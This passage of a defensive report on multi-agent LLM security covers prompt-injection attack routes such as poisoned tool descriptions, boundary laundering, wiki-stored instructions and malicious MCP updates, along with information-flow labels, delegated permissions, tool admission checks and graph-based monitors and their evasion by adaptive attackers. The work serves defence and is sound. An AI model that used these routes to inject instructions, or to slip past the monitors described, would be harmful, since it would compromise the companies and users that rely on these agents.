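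The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, which adapts an existing injection benchmark by splitting its tools among several agents. The figures are attack success rates over 949 cases for each model and set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
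| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent accounts for almost all of the improvement. The last step, from 0.2% to zero, involves only about nine of 4,745 runs. All of those remaining attacks worked by boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL is designed to prevent, and this is better evidence for the second channel than the small drop in the rate. The attacks were fixed in advance and too weak to affect GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the table can't show how much the defences would help that model.

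The protection substantially reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step when a result showed that the task needed one. In some runs, a sub-agent returned data for the wrong dates and the parent agent continued anyway.

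Customers' email would be hard for such a system to handle, because the next step often depends on the email's content. The ticket agent's plan could include separate branches for fault reports, refunds and complaints. Multi-CaMeL would then let a stranger choose a branch by writing the right sort of email, but not create a new one. The example company's structure is also less tidy than those of the systems in the proof, because three agents can call the knowledge agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest treating each new caller as the start of a new session, but leave shared memory and free conversation between agents for later work.

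### Information-flow rules

A permission check allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that information-flow control also tracks the data afterwards, using labels that record its origin. A company can use labels for secrecy, to keep payroll data away from the ticket agent, or for integrity, to keep a stranger's email from influencing payroll, but these two uses need different rules.

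*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a system for keeping information secret. It replaces free conversation between agents with messages that have declared fields, such as a patient's name, phone number and age. Software intercepts each message before delivery and checks it against written rules for that sender and recipient. It can then deliver the message, deliver it and log a warning, mask some fields, or block it. The rules can also depend on timing. In one test system, a hospital's outreach agent may contact patients only if another agent has looked them up within the past hour.

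In the same hospital system, a data analyst agent finds patients who need screening, and the framework's group chat sends its message to everyone. Maris checks the message for each recipient, so the outreach agent gets the names and phone numbers, while the supervisor and epidemiologist agents get the same message with those fields masked.

Without Maris, a compromised epidemiologist agent obtained patient details in 80% of runs just by listening, and in 75% when it also sent injected requests. In a travel-booking system, a compromised hotel agent obtained details meant for the flight agent every time. With Maris, these rates fell to zero and the agents still completed all the tasks. The checks and longer instructions added about 5% to the running time.

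The tests were small, with 20 tasks per system on GPT-4o-mini, and the baseline was easy to beat because the group chat sends everything to everyone. Maris checks declared fields exactly, without using a model to judge them, but an agent could presumably get past a rule that masks the phone field by putting the number in a general text field. Someone also has to write the rules in a formal language. GPT-4o produced usable versions of two rules in 19 of 20 attempts, and the other attempt blocked legitimate work because of a misplaced quotation mark.

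*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop harmful actions as well as leaks. It labels sensitive sources, such as credentials, and risky actions, such as sending data outside or running code. The labels follow the work from agent to agent. It holds back any irreversible action until it has checked the whole chain, so it can block an email containing a password even if one agent read the password, another reworded it and a third was about to send it.

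On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. Most of these benchmarks use harmful requests from users, so they are only indirect evidence of how well SafeFlow would stop an attack in a stranger's email. SafeFlow also interfered less with useful work than CaMeL did on AssetOpsBench, though the two were tested on different benchmarks. This is probably in part because SafeFlow still lets agents change their plans. The tradeoff is that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that they fail.

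*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a middle option between the two. CaMeL's quarantined model never has tools, but in this design a sub-agent may use tools freely until it reads untrusted data, after which the label restricts what it can call. The knowledge agent could search the wiki and still contact the HR agent, but it would lose that ability once it opened a customer's email.

### Permission rules

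Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text demanding payment. The orchestrator passes this text to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the finance agent pays with its own valid credential. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but not that the user only wanted a summary.

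Permission rules prevent this by narrowing rights at each hand-off. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent's authority to the intersection of the whole delegation chain. With U for the user's rights, T for the rights the task needs, and A₁ to Aₙ for the rights of the agents in the chain, the effective rights are

E = U ∩ T ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

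No two agents in the example company have a system in common, so if A₁ and A₂ contained only the systems each agent can open itself, their intersection would be empty and no agent could help another. An agent's rights in the formula therefore have to include what it may request from other agents. The table applies the formula with these broader rights to an engineer who asks the knowledge agent which version is live.

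| | Read live version | Restart service | Deploy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge agent, by request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deployment agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effective rights | Yes | No | No |

If text injected into the wiki now makes the deployment agent attempt a restart, the attempt fails, even though the engineer and both agents could normally arrange a restart.

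An agent's access should be limited by the user's rights because the agent may have more access than the person it serves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can open the HR database but the employee can't, so the agent should refuse. Limiting access to what the task requires matters when the user has broad rights. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the agents acted with an administrator's authority, so checking the user's rights would not have stopped them from copying a restricted ticket. Limiting them to the rights needed to categorise a ticket would have stopped it.

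#### Carrying narrower rights from agent to agent

An agent that receives a forwarded login token can usually reuse it elsewhere. Several methods together can prevent this.

The login service can issue a token that names a single recipient, and every other service must reject that token. When the ticket agent needs the knowledge agent's help, it uses token exchange: it presents its own token to the login service and receives a new one that names the knowledge agent. The new token can still identify the engineer and can carry fewer rights than the old one. The login service can also tie the new token to the recipient's key, as Lotfi and colleagues propose.

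MCP forbids a server from passing its client's token to another system. The server must obtain a separate token for that system instead. Some servers in Kraishan's census appeared to break this rule.

The login service also has to know which program is asking. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, gives each program a short-lived identity that others can verify, so the deployment agent doesn't need a permanent password in a file. This identity shows that a request came from the deployment agent's program, but not which user or task the program is working for. Agentic JWT, a newer proposal, is meant to supply that information with tokens that tie an agent's authority to the user's intent and the workflow. Yang and colleagues count it among early work on delegation over several hops, and regard preserving the user's intent as it is summarized and reworded as an open problem.

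According to Surapani and colleagues, the permission systems of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds can restrict which kinds of tools or services an agent uses, but the agent's credential doesn't encode which user's task justifies a call. Ordinary permissions such as "read files" don't specify which files, for what purpose, or when the task is over.

Somebody therefore has to define T, and users tend to write vague instructions like "sort out these tickets". If a model reads the tickets before deciding which rights that instruction requires, an attacker may be able to widen the task through text in a ticket. Permission rules also don't prevent misuse of rights that a task needs. An agent allowed to read a calendar, an inbox and a contact list may infer something from all three that none of them reveals alone.

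An agent's permissions can also change during a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a company that withdraws a permission has to interrupt agents that are already running, because a check at the start of the task won't catch the change. Sub-agents may also keep working after the company shuts down the agent that started them.

### From seven systems to four

Suppose the example company adopts a rule that any task that begins with outside email can't go beyond the knowledge agent. The ticket agent's program marks each such task before the model reads the email. The mark travels in the task's token, and the software in front of the HR and deployment agents rejects any request that carries it.

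The rule reduces the number of systems the ticket agent can reach from seven to four: the mailbox, ticket store, wiki and document store. The agent can no longer reach payroll, the code repository or the production cluster. Sending a hundred emails gets an attacker no further along this route than sending one, because the rule applies whether or not the text manipulates a model.

The rule also breaks legitimate jobs, including the customer's question about the export button.

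| Email from outside | What no longer works | A way to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reports a faulty button | Asking the deployment agent for the live version | The deployment agent publishes the version number on an internal page |
| Former employee wants a tax statement | Passing the request to the HR agent | HR staff confirm who is asking and start a new task |
| Supplier warns of a flaw in a software library | Checking the code repository and updating the library | An engineer reads the warning and approves a specific update |

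The customer's question doesn't need human approval. If the deployment agent regularly publishes the version number on a page, the knowledge agent can look it up without sending a request. The page should contain only the number, since any free text on it would enter the knowledge agent's input.

Alternatively, the company could give mail tasks the single right to read the live version through a fixed request that cannot include the customer's words. Reach would rise to five systems, but the stranger would gain only a version number. This limit is effective only if the deployment agent's program uses the task's narrow token and cannot fall back on the agent's own broad login to the cluster.

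The other two jobs do need a person's approval. If an HR employee clicks "allow" and the system forwards the original email, any hidden instruction goes with it. It would be safer for the employee to choose the former colleague's name and the document from a form. The HR agent then receives a request written by staff and sends the document to the address already on file, even if the email gives a different one.

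Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the exact action, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the action, and letting them narrow the request or approve it only once. They would require approval only for consequential steps such as payments, deletions and deployments, so that people keep reading the requests. If 300 emails arrive each day and one in ten needs the deployment agent, staff would face 30 approvals a day. Publishing the version number might remove most of them. The remaining requests that arrived at night would still have to wait until morning.

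### Do labels survive when a model rewrites the text?

The four-system boundary depends on a mark that identifies outside mail, but models often rewrite text, and the mark can be lost when they do. If a stranger's email leads the knowledge agent to search for salary bands, the search may contain none of the email's words. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls influence explicit when parts of the outside text appear in the output, perhaps in altered form, and implicit when the text only affects the decision to produce that output. Software that looks for similar wording would probably miss implicit influence.

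SafeFlow works less well when labels are lost between agents. When Dai, Ying and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass from one agent to another, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. Attacks designed to hide labels, split the work differently or disguise the tools succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. Without a defence, the rate was far higher, at 84% to 88%, but an attacker with several tries would still have a good chance against SafeFlow. SafeFlow also relies on a model to assign some labels and reconstruct what happened, and that model can make mistakes.

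The company can avoid the problem by labelling everything a model produces after it reads outside text, whatever the wording, so that rewriting can't remove the label. The mark on the example company's mail tasks works this way because it is attached to the whole task, not to individual sentences.

This method has the opposite fault, because labels accumulate. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive. If the knowledge agent saves a summary of a customer's ticket to the wiki, the page needs the ticket's label, and so does any task that later reads the page. After a few months, a task that answers an engineer's ordinary question might read a labelled page and lose access to the deployment agent. The company could have staff review pages and remove labels, or keep customer material in a separate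 part of the wiki. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified signature from a known maintainer could justify a looser label on some documents.

Even careful tracking in code can have gaps, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge one in the CaMeL interpreter that multi-CaMeL inherits. If a program sets a value according to an untrusted condition, the interpreter may still treat the value as trusted. Rewriting is therefore a serious objection to labels that software infers from the text. It is a weaker objection to labels that attach automatically, and the bigger problem with those is that they block work.

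### Which routes stay open?

Yang and colleagues point out that closing one path achieves little if the attacker can produce the same effect by another. The boundary after the knowledge agent leaves at least five other paths open.

| Route | Why the boundary misses it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A mail task writes to the wiki, and an internal task reads the page later | The later task didn't begin with mail | Keep the label with the page, or stop mail tasks from writing there |
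| The page-fetching tool contacts an internal server | No other agent takes part | A network rule for the tool server |
| A file or cache that ordinary software loads, as in the Cline attack | The software isn't an agent and checks no mark | Separate storage for jobs that hold important credentials |
| An employee pastes the email into a request to the HR agent | The task began with an employee | Rights limited to what the task needs |
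| A poisoned tool description in the registry | All four agents load it directly | Fewer tools per agent, and checks before admission |

The wiki poses the most serious risk, because an engineer's task can carry an instruction stored there to payroll and production, which brings the ticket agent's reach back to seven. Its reach stays at four only if the company also controls what mail tasks can leave behind. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing memory and privileges between agents may be a more lasting defence than filtering prompts.

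Poisoned tool descriptions can get past even the strictest of these systems, CaMeL. Its planning model never reads a tool's output, but it has to read the tool descriptions to write its program, and CaMeL treats them as trusted. If the currency converter's description contains an attacker's instruction, the planning model may add the attacker's step to its plan before any outside data arrives. The interpreter will then carry out that plan unless a separate policy forbids the call.

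## What should be checked before a tool or agent is admitted, and after it changes?

A poisoned tool description can get past even strict boundaries between agents, so the example company needs to examine the currency converter before any agent loads it. The company should check who owns the converter's name, record where the code came from, and review the code and tool descriptions. If the converter passes, the company should give it only to agents that need it, and restrict them to an exact version and network address. Any later change to the converter should require new approval.

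### Checking the name and recording the source

The official MCP Registry does part of the first step. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules, lists four checks on new entries. The registry verifies ownership of names, verifies ownership of packages, limits which package sites an entry may use, and limits what extra metadata the publisher may add. For npm packages, for example, it accepts only the public npm site.

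None of these checks examines the server's code. The MCP Registry maintainers also limit the length of free-text fields and are considering AI-based spam detection. They can remove entries by hand, but under their moderation policy they remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A working server with an unintentional security flaw would presumably stay.

A name that contains a company's domain, such as com.microsoft in the MCP Registry FAQ, is better evidence of who makes a product than a GitHub username. The administrator should therefore start at the maker's website and follow its link to the server. Doing so would probably have exposed postmark-mcp, because Postmark had not published its own server on npm.

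The next step is to record the package's provenance, meaning the source code it came from, the system that built it and the account that published it. If every version of the converter has come from the same automated build, a version uploaded by hand should stand out. This might have caught the altered version of Cline, which someone published with a stolen token. Provenance wouldn't help against an attacker who had corrupted the build itself, because the malicious package would have a genuine record.

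### Reviewing code and tool descriptions

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an information sheet released on 20 May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advises organisations that audit code to apply their strictest rules to MCP servers. It also warns that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

Software can do some of this review. MCPInspect, a program by Li and Gao, screens a server in four steps before anyone installs it:

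1. It checks that the server's link works, that nobody else could register the account name in the link, and that the repository isn't empty.
2. If it finds no problem, it downloads the code and runs Semgrep, a tool that searches code for dangerous patterns.
3. It locates the code behind each tool and checks whether any of those patterns occur there.
4. It searches the tool descriptions for phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, and for labels meant to attract the model's attention.

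Li and Gao inspected 41 of the 377 servers that MCPInspect had flagged as vulnerable on mcp.so and confirmed 37 of them, or about 90%. They counted a finding as real if a tool's input could reach a dangerous operation without validation. MCPInspect can miss tools that a server creates in a loop instead of defining one by one. Like the census scanner, it would probably also miss persuasive descriptions that contain no blunt commands.

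### How much is a scanner's warning worth?

The share of a scanner's findings that turn out to be real is its precision:

precision = real findings ÷ all findings

Kraishan measured this separately for seven kinds of weakness in the registry census, checking 42 findings of each kind by hand.

| Weakness | Real findings out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 39 | 0.93 |
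| Passes on a caller's login token | 33 | 0.79 |
| Open to network requests without proper access control | 30 | 0.71 |
| Fetches addresses without checking them | 30 | 0.71 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 0.24 |
| Command or code injection | 7 | 0.17 |

The scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection. At a precision of 0.17, only about 25 of them would have the flaw. A company that rejected all 152 would therefore reject about five sound servers for every vulnerable one. This estimate is rough because the precision comes from a sample of 42, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.31.

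The differences between the rows make sense, because a dependency without a fixed version is visible in a single line of a file. Detecting command injection requires determining whether outside text can reach a command, which simple pattern matching can't do. Kraishan suggests letting the more precise checks block a server automatically, and tracing the data flow behind the other checks' findings before a person reviews them.

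Other scanners have the same problem. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 unique servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of them risky. Fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were real, and the scanners often disagreed with one another. A warning that nearly every server gets doesn't help an administrator choose between two currency converters.

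Precision also doesn't measure what a scanner misses. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack, and the scanner mcp-scan flagged four of them. A clean result for one of these servers would have been almost no evidence that it was safe, however few false alarms the scanner raised.

### Checking agent cards with SecCard

A company that lets its agents call outside A2A agents has to review their cards too. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SecCard to do this before an orchestrator's model reads a card. It has three layers:

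- **Layer 1** checks that the card contains all eight fields that A2A requires.
- **Layer 2A** applies fixed rules. It converts look-alike characters to ordinary letters, then adds up points for signs such as direct commands, unsupported performance claims, suspicious addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's description. A score of 3 to 7 makes a card suspicious, and 8 or more makes it malicious.
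- **Layer 2B** gives the card's text to a separate language model, the judge. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it can't make it do anything except return a wrong verdict.

The researchers tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. For the first set, they took 60 benign cards from the internet and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation in their taxonomy. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulated cards from scratch. The third was all 310 real cards from their scan, including 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious. Recall is the share of bad cards that a judge caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cards it rejected.

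| Judge | Altered cards: recall | Altered cards: false positives | Synthetic cards: recall | Real cards: recall | Real cards: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
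| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

The best judge, GPT-5.5, rejected only one of the 60 unaltered cards (1.7%). On the real cards, it caught 25 of the 28 bad ones but also rejected 14 good ones, so more than a third of its rejections were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every bad card but rejected almost half of the good ones, too many for it to be used for automatic admission.

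The recall figures aren't comparable across all the columns. On the altered and synthetic cards, a malicious card counted as detected only if a judge labelled it "malicious", whereas on the real cards "suspicious" was enough. The attacks were also fixed in advance, but an attacker who could test a card against the same judge might keep rewriting it until it passed.

### Granting tools and pinning versions

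If the converter passes review, only the HR agent should get it. NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a public weather tool, for example, is kept separate from tools that handle health or financial records.

The company should then pin the converter, which means the HR agent runs one exact version rather than the publisher's latest release. The company should record the version number and the package's cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Before each installation, the company's software recalculates the digest and compares it with the recorded value.

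Pinning has to include the libraries the server uses. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on real MCP servers, repeated them a day later, and found that four tools had changed, after allowing for how much each tool's answers normally varied. Every changed response was an error message from a library the servers had not pinned, so a fresh installation had picked up a different version. The change was harmless, but a malicious version of the library could have arrived the same way.

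If the converter runs on someone else's machine, the company can't pin its code. It can still pin the host, as Kraishan recommends, and the tool definitions. With H for the function that calculates a digest, the client computes

D = H(tool names, descriptions and parameter definitions)

when the administrator approves the converter, and again whenever it fetches the tool list. If the two values differ, the client should withhold the new definitions from the model until someone has approved them.

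The client has to prepare the text the same way each time before computing its digest. The original program removed stray spaces first, and when Bharti compared digests without that step, 34 of 781 verdicts wrongly appeared out of date.

### What do a signature, a digest and a private registry guarantee?

These three protections do different jobs, as the postmark-mcp update that stole users' emails shows.

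| Protection | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Effect on the malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this content | Whether that person is honest, or someone stole the key | None, if the developer signed the update |
| Digest | The file is identical to the one the company recorded | Who made the file, and whether it was safe to begin with | Blocks it until someone records the new digest |
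| Private registry | Only people with write access can add or change entries | Whether they review entries well, and whether applications also use other sources | Blocks it if the registry keeps its own copy of the approved version |

A digest would have stopped the update from installing automatically, but an administrator could still have approved it. Catching the theft required someone to compare the two versions and notice one added line.

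### Who may write to the internal registry?

A small group of administrators should approve entries, and nobody should approve a server they submitted. Agents should only be able to read the registry. If the knowledge agent could edit it, a stranger's email could influence that agent alone and still change a tool description that all four agents load. The email would then reach payroll without using the links the company had blocked.

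Write access can also be indirect. If the registry's entries are files in the code repository, the deployment agent may be able to change them even though nobody gave it access to the registry. Cline's sorting agent had this kind of indirect access through a shared cache. If the internal registry automatically copies updates from the public one, every publisher it copies from can in effect write to it.

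An agent that lacks a tool can ask for one. The request should go to a person, who looks for the tool independently rather than installing whatever the agent suggests, since that suggestion may have come from a hostile web page.

NSA recommends scanning the network regularly to find servers that employees have added by hand, and keeping an inventory of every deployed server and its version.

### Why isn't one approval enough?

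The NSA warns that a server that a company already trusts can often change its behavior without approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, legitimate server. A client that compared digests of the tool definitions would have detected the switch.

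In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sort 49 attacks by which of six layers of an MCP system should stop them: the model, the host application, the client, the server, the network, or the registry with its supply chain. Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest point where someone could prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if prevention fails. Rug pulls require both, because the registry can judge only what a server presents at approval, and the host application has to catch bad behaviour that starts later. Even a pinned package can contain code that becomes harmful only on a certain date, with no change to its digest.

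Rostamzadeh and colleagues also mapped 13 existing defences onto the 49 attacks. Eleven of the 13 cover tool poisoning, but none covers poisoned messages between agents, and the most persistent gaps are in the host application, the network and the supply chain. A defence counts as covering an attack if its design could reasonably stop that attack, so coverage doesn't measure how often the defence works. For example, mcp-scan is one of the eleven, but it found only four of the 120 malicious servers. *MCP-38* (2026) uses a different list of threats and also reports limited coverage, with five security tools together covering at most 18 of 38 categories.

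### How much work is it to recheck everything?

Of the servers that changed in Kraishan's census, at least half first changed on the day they were published, and three quarters within about a week. Waiting a week before the first review would therefore avoid much wasted work.

Waiting before installing updates also gives other people time to find a malicious one. The altered version of Cline was available for about eight hours, so a company that waited a day would have avoided it. But the delay would also leave a known flaw unpatched for another day, so urgent security fixes need a faster review.

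Suppose the example company uses 50 servers from the public registry. In Bharti's data, about 1.47% of entries changed on a typical day, which would mean about 22 changes a month across the 50, most of them from a few busy servers. If the company pins its versions and reviews updates once a month, then at Bharti's 30-day rate of 11.9% it would compare about six servers with their approved versions instead of examining 22 separate changes. About two of the six would have a new description.

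These averages may not fit the servers a particular company chooses. They also understate the work, because they leave out changes to tool definitions and because a small edit to an entry may come with a large code change. Still, a monthly review of six servers looks manageable for most companies that can maintain an internal registry.

The company can't set this kind of schedule for remote servers, because their operators decide when the tools change. If the converter's definitions change, the HR agent can't use it until someone approves the new definitions. NSA recommends running MCP servers locally where possible. The company would then have to maintain the converter itself, but it could decide when to update it.

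## What can monitoring detect, and what does recovery require?

Boundaries and admission checks still leave an attacker some routes, such as a wiki page that carries a stranger's instruction into an engineer's task. The example company must therefore be able to detect an attack, work out how far it got and undo the damage. All three depend on what the agents' software recorded beforehand.

### What to record

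The NSA's guidance calls for audit trails. For a system of several agents, each record needs at least seven fields.

| Field | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Sender | Who made this particular request |
| Original requester | Who started the task, which A2A doesn't pass along |
| Source of the content | Which email, page or reply the request drew on |
| Tool call | What the agent did, including the arguments and the result |
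| Credential | Which login the agent used and may have exposed |
| Tool version | Which code and description the agent had loaded |
| Task identifier | Which events at different agents belong together |

Suppose the company has adopted the rule that keeps mail tasks away from the HR and deployment agents. On Monday a stranger reports an export fault, and on Thursday an engineer asks the knowledge agent to fix slow exports.

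| Time | Task | Original requester | Sender | Tool call | Source of the content | Credential | Tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:02 | 101 | Customer | Customer | Ticket agent opens ticket 88 | Email | Ticket login | Tickets 3.1 |
| Mon 09:04 | 101 | Customer | Ticket agent | Knowledge agent saves page "Export faults" | Ticket 88 | Wiki login | Wiki 2.4 |
| Thu 14:10 | 245 | Engineer | Engineer | Knowledge agent reads "Export faults" | Engineer's question | Wiki login | Wiki 2.4 |
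| Thu 14:11 | 245 | Engineer | Knowledge agent | Deployment agent turns off the access check on exports | Page "Export faults" | Cluster login | Cluster 5.0 |

Each row looks like ordinary work because agents open tickets, save summaries, look up faults and change settings every day. A reader has to follow the rows in sequence to see that a stranger's email led to a disabled access check.

An investigator who searched for task 245 would find only an engineer's request. The task identifier connects events at different agents, but this attack crossed from one task to another, and only the source column links the two. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, makes the same distinction between logs of what happened and execution graphs of what depended on what.

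Few researchers record these dependencies. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 kept full traces of each run, but only one of the 20 reported an explicit dependency graph. Even a complete graph doesn't prove that the email caused the change. The investigator would have to run the task again without the suspect page and see whether the deployment agent still turned off the check.

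The source column is the hardest to fill in. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on an agent's own memory, instructions and configuration files. In all 21 attacks and 21 matching normal runs, the operating system's records identified the changed file and the program that changed it, but they looked the same whether the change was malicious or legitimate. In eight of the attacks, the hostile text had arrived in a user message or over the network, so the operating system had no file to connect to the change. The agent's own software therefore has to record what the model read before each action.

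The company should store these records where no agent can alter them. It should also limit who can read them, because a log with every argument and result would contain payroll data.

### A monitor beside one agent or over the whole graph?

A monitor that watches only the deployment agent would see only the last row of the log, a settings change for an engineer. A monitor that receives records from all four agents could connect that change to Monday's email. But Yang and colleagues point out that a local monitor may have a more detailed history of its agent, while a central monitor often has coarser logs. A central monitor also collects sensitive data in one place, which makes it a valuable target.

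*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, which focuses on individual agents. It gives each one a personality questionnaire, follows up with questions based on an interrogation technique, and compares the answers with the agent's behaviour in the group. This could expose an agent with hidden instructions to sabotage the work. It seems less suited to the export attack, in which every agent is honestly trying to help.

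*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor checking each agent separately would have detected very little change. The researchers attacked one agent in a group of six and compared numerical summaries of the agents' states with those from a normal run. No single agent's state differed by more than 3%, but the combined state differed by 52%. This is one pilot run, and the 52% figure depends heavily on how the researchers combined the states. A plain average of the six states would normally have differed by about 3% or less.

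### Detectors that use the graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an early graph-based detector. After each round of conversation, it converts the agents' messages to numbers and builds a graph with agents as points and messages as links. A graph neural network, which combines each agent's data with its neighbours', estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags. The researchers trained it on simulated conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers.

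In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain answered common-sense questions while some of them spread false answers. At the start, 29% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers. By the third round, the figure was 46% without a defence and 28% with the G-Safeguard detector. G-Safeguard stopped the spread but barely reduced the initial damage. The researchers acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker.

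G-Safeguard also worked in larger groups than those it was trained on. With 80 agents, it cut the share of compromised agents from 23% to 2%. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks through tools succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it, in all four arrangements of agents.

PropGuard, from Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, also looks for the origin of an attack and tries to repair it:

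1. **Build a graph over time.** Each agent gets a separate point for every round, so the graph shows when a message arrived as well as who sent it.
2. **Choose where to look.** A quick scoring model marks suspicious replies.
3. **Follow the connections.** A small language model starts from those replies and explores the messages, memories and tool results around them.
4. **Repair the source.** PropGuard finds the earliest harmful points and corrects them, for instance by cleaning a memory entry. It then reruns the later steps that depended on them.

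Yan and colleagues compared PropGuard with other defences on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents. The figures below are the shares of agents compromised when agents were linked at random.

| Defence | False answers | Attack through tools | Attack through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 48% | 46% |
| AgentXposed | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| AgentSafe | 45% | 25% | 44% |
| G-Safeguard | 27% | 25% | 18% |
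| PropGuard | 18% | 7% | 8% |

G-Safeguard and PropGuard, which use the graph, did better overall, but local controls can work well in particular cases. AgentSafe, a local control, checks permissions on individual messages and memories. When tool attacks targeted a chain of agents, it reduced the share of agents compromised from 44% to 10%, compared with 27% for G-Safeguard and 6% for PropGuard.

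SAIGuard checks a message before delivery, when the company can still prevent the harm. It adds the message to a numerical model of the recipient and estimates how the effect would spread through the group, without running the agents themselves. A second component, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It should do this badly when a message pushes the group into an unusual state. SAIGuard flags the message if the reconstruction error exceeds

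threshold = m + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where *m* is the median error on normal traffic and MAD is the median distance from *m*. For errors that follow a bell curve, this is about three standard deviations above the average. SAIGuard blocks a suspicious message from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, it asks the sender to write it again.

The main tests used eight agents and three attacks at a time. The average success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 34.6% without a defence to 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Task accuracy rose from 64% without a defence to 90% with SAIGuard. SAIGuard reads only text, so it could miss an instruction in an image.

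#### Attackers who know about the detector

The published tests of G-Safeguard, PropGuard and SAIGuard used fixed attacks, mostly from existing datasets, so they don't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knew about them and adapted.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph method for detecting malicious agents. The method scores each message by whether its recipient agreed with it (1), ignored it (0) or disagreed (−1). It then works backwards from the group's final answer to calculate how much each agent contributed, and flags agents whose scores differ greatly from the rest. It normally identified more than 90% of malicious agents, but 81 to 82% when the attackers knew the system.

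That is a fairly small drop, but the agents in the main tests were debating exam questions. The method also needs a final answer before it can start, so it could not stop an agent from making a payment during the discussion.

### Five malicious messages in 100,000

Suppose the company's agents exchange 100,000 messages a day, of which five are malicious. A detector checks every message, catching 95% of the malicious ones (its recall) and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

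- True alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in 210 is real. Checking every alert, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours a day. Even perfect recall would add just one true alert every four days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one false alarm in every 21,000 normal messages.

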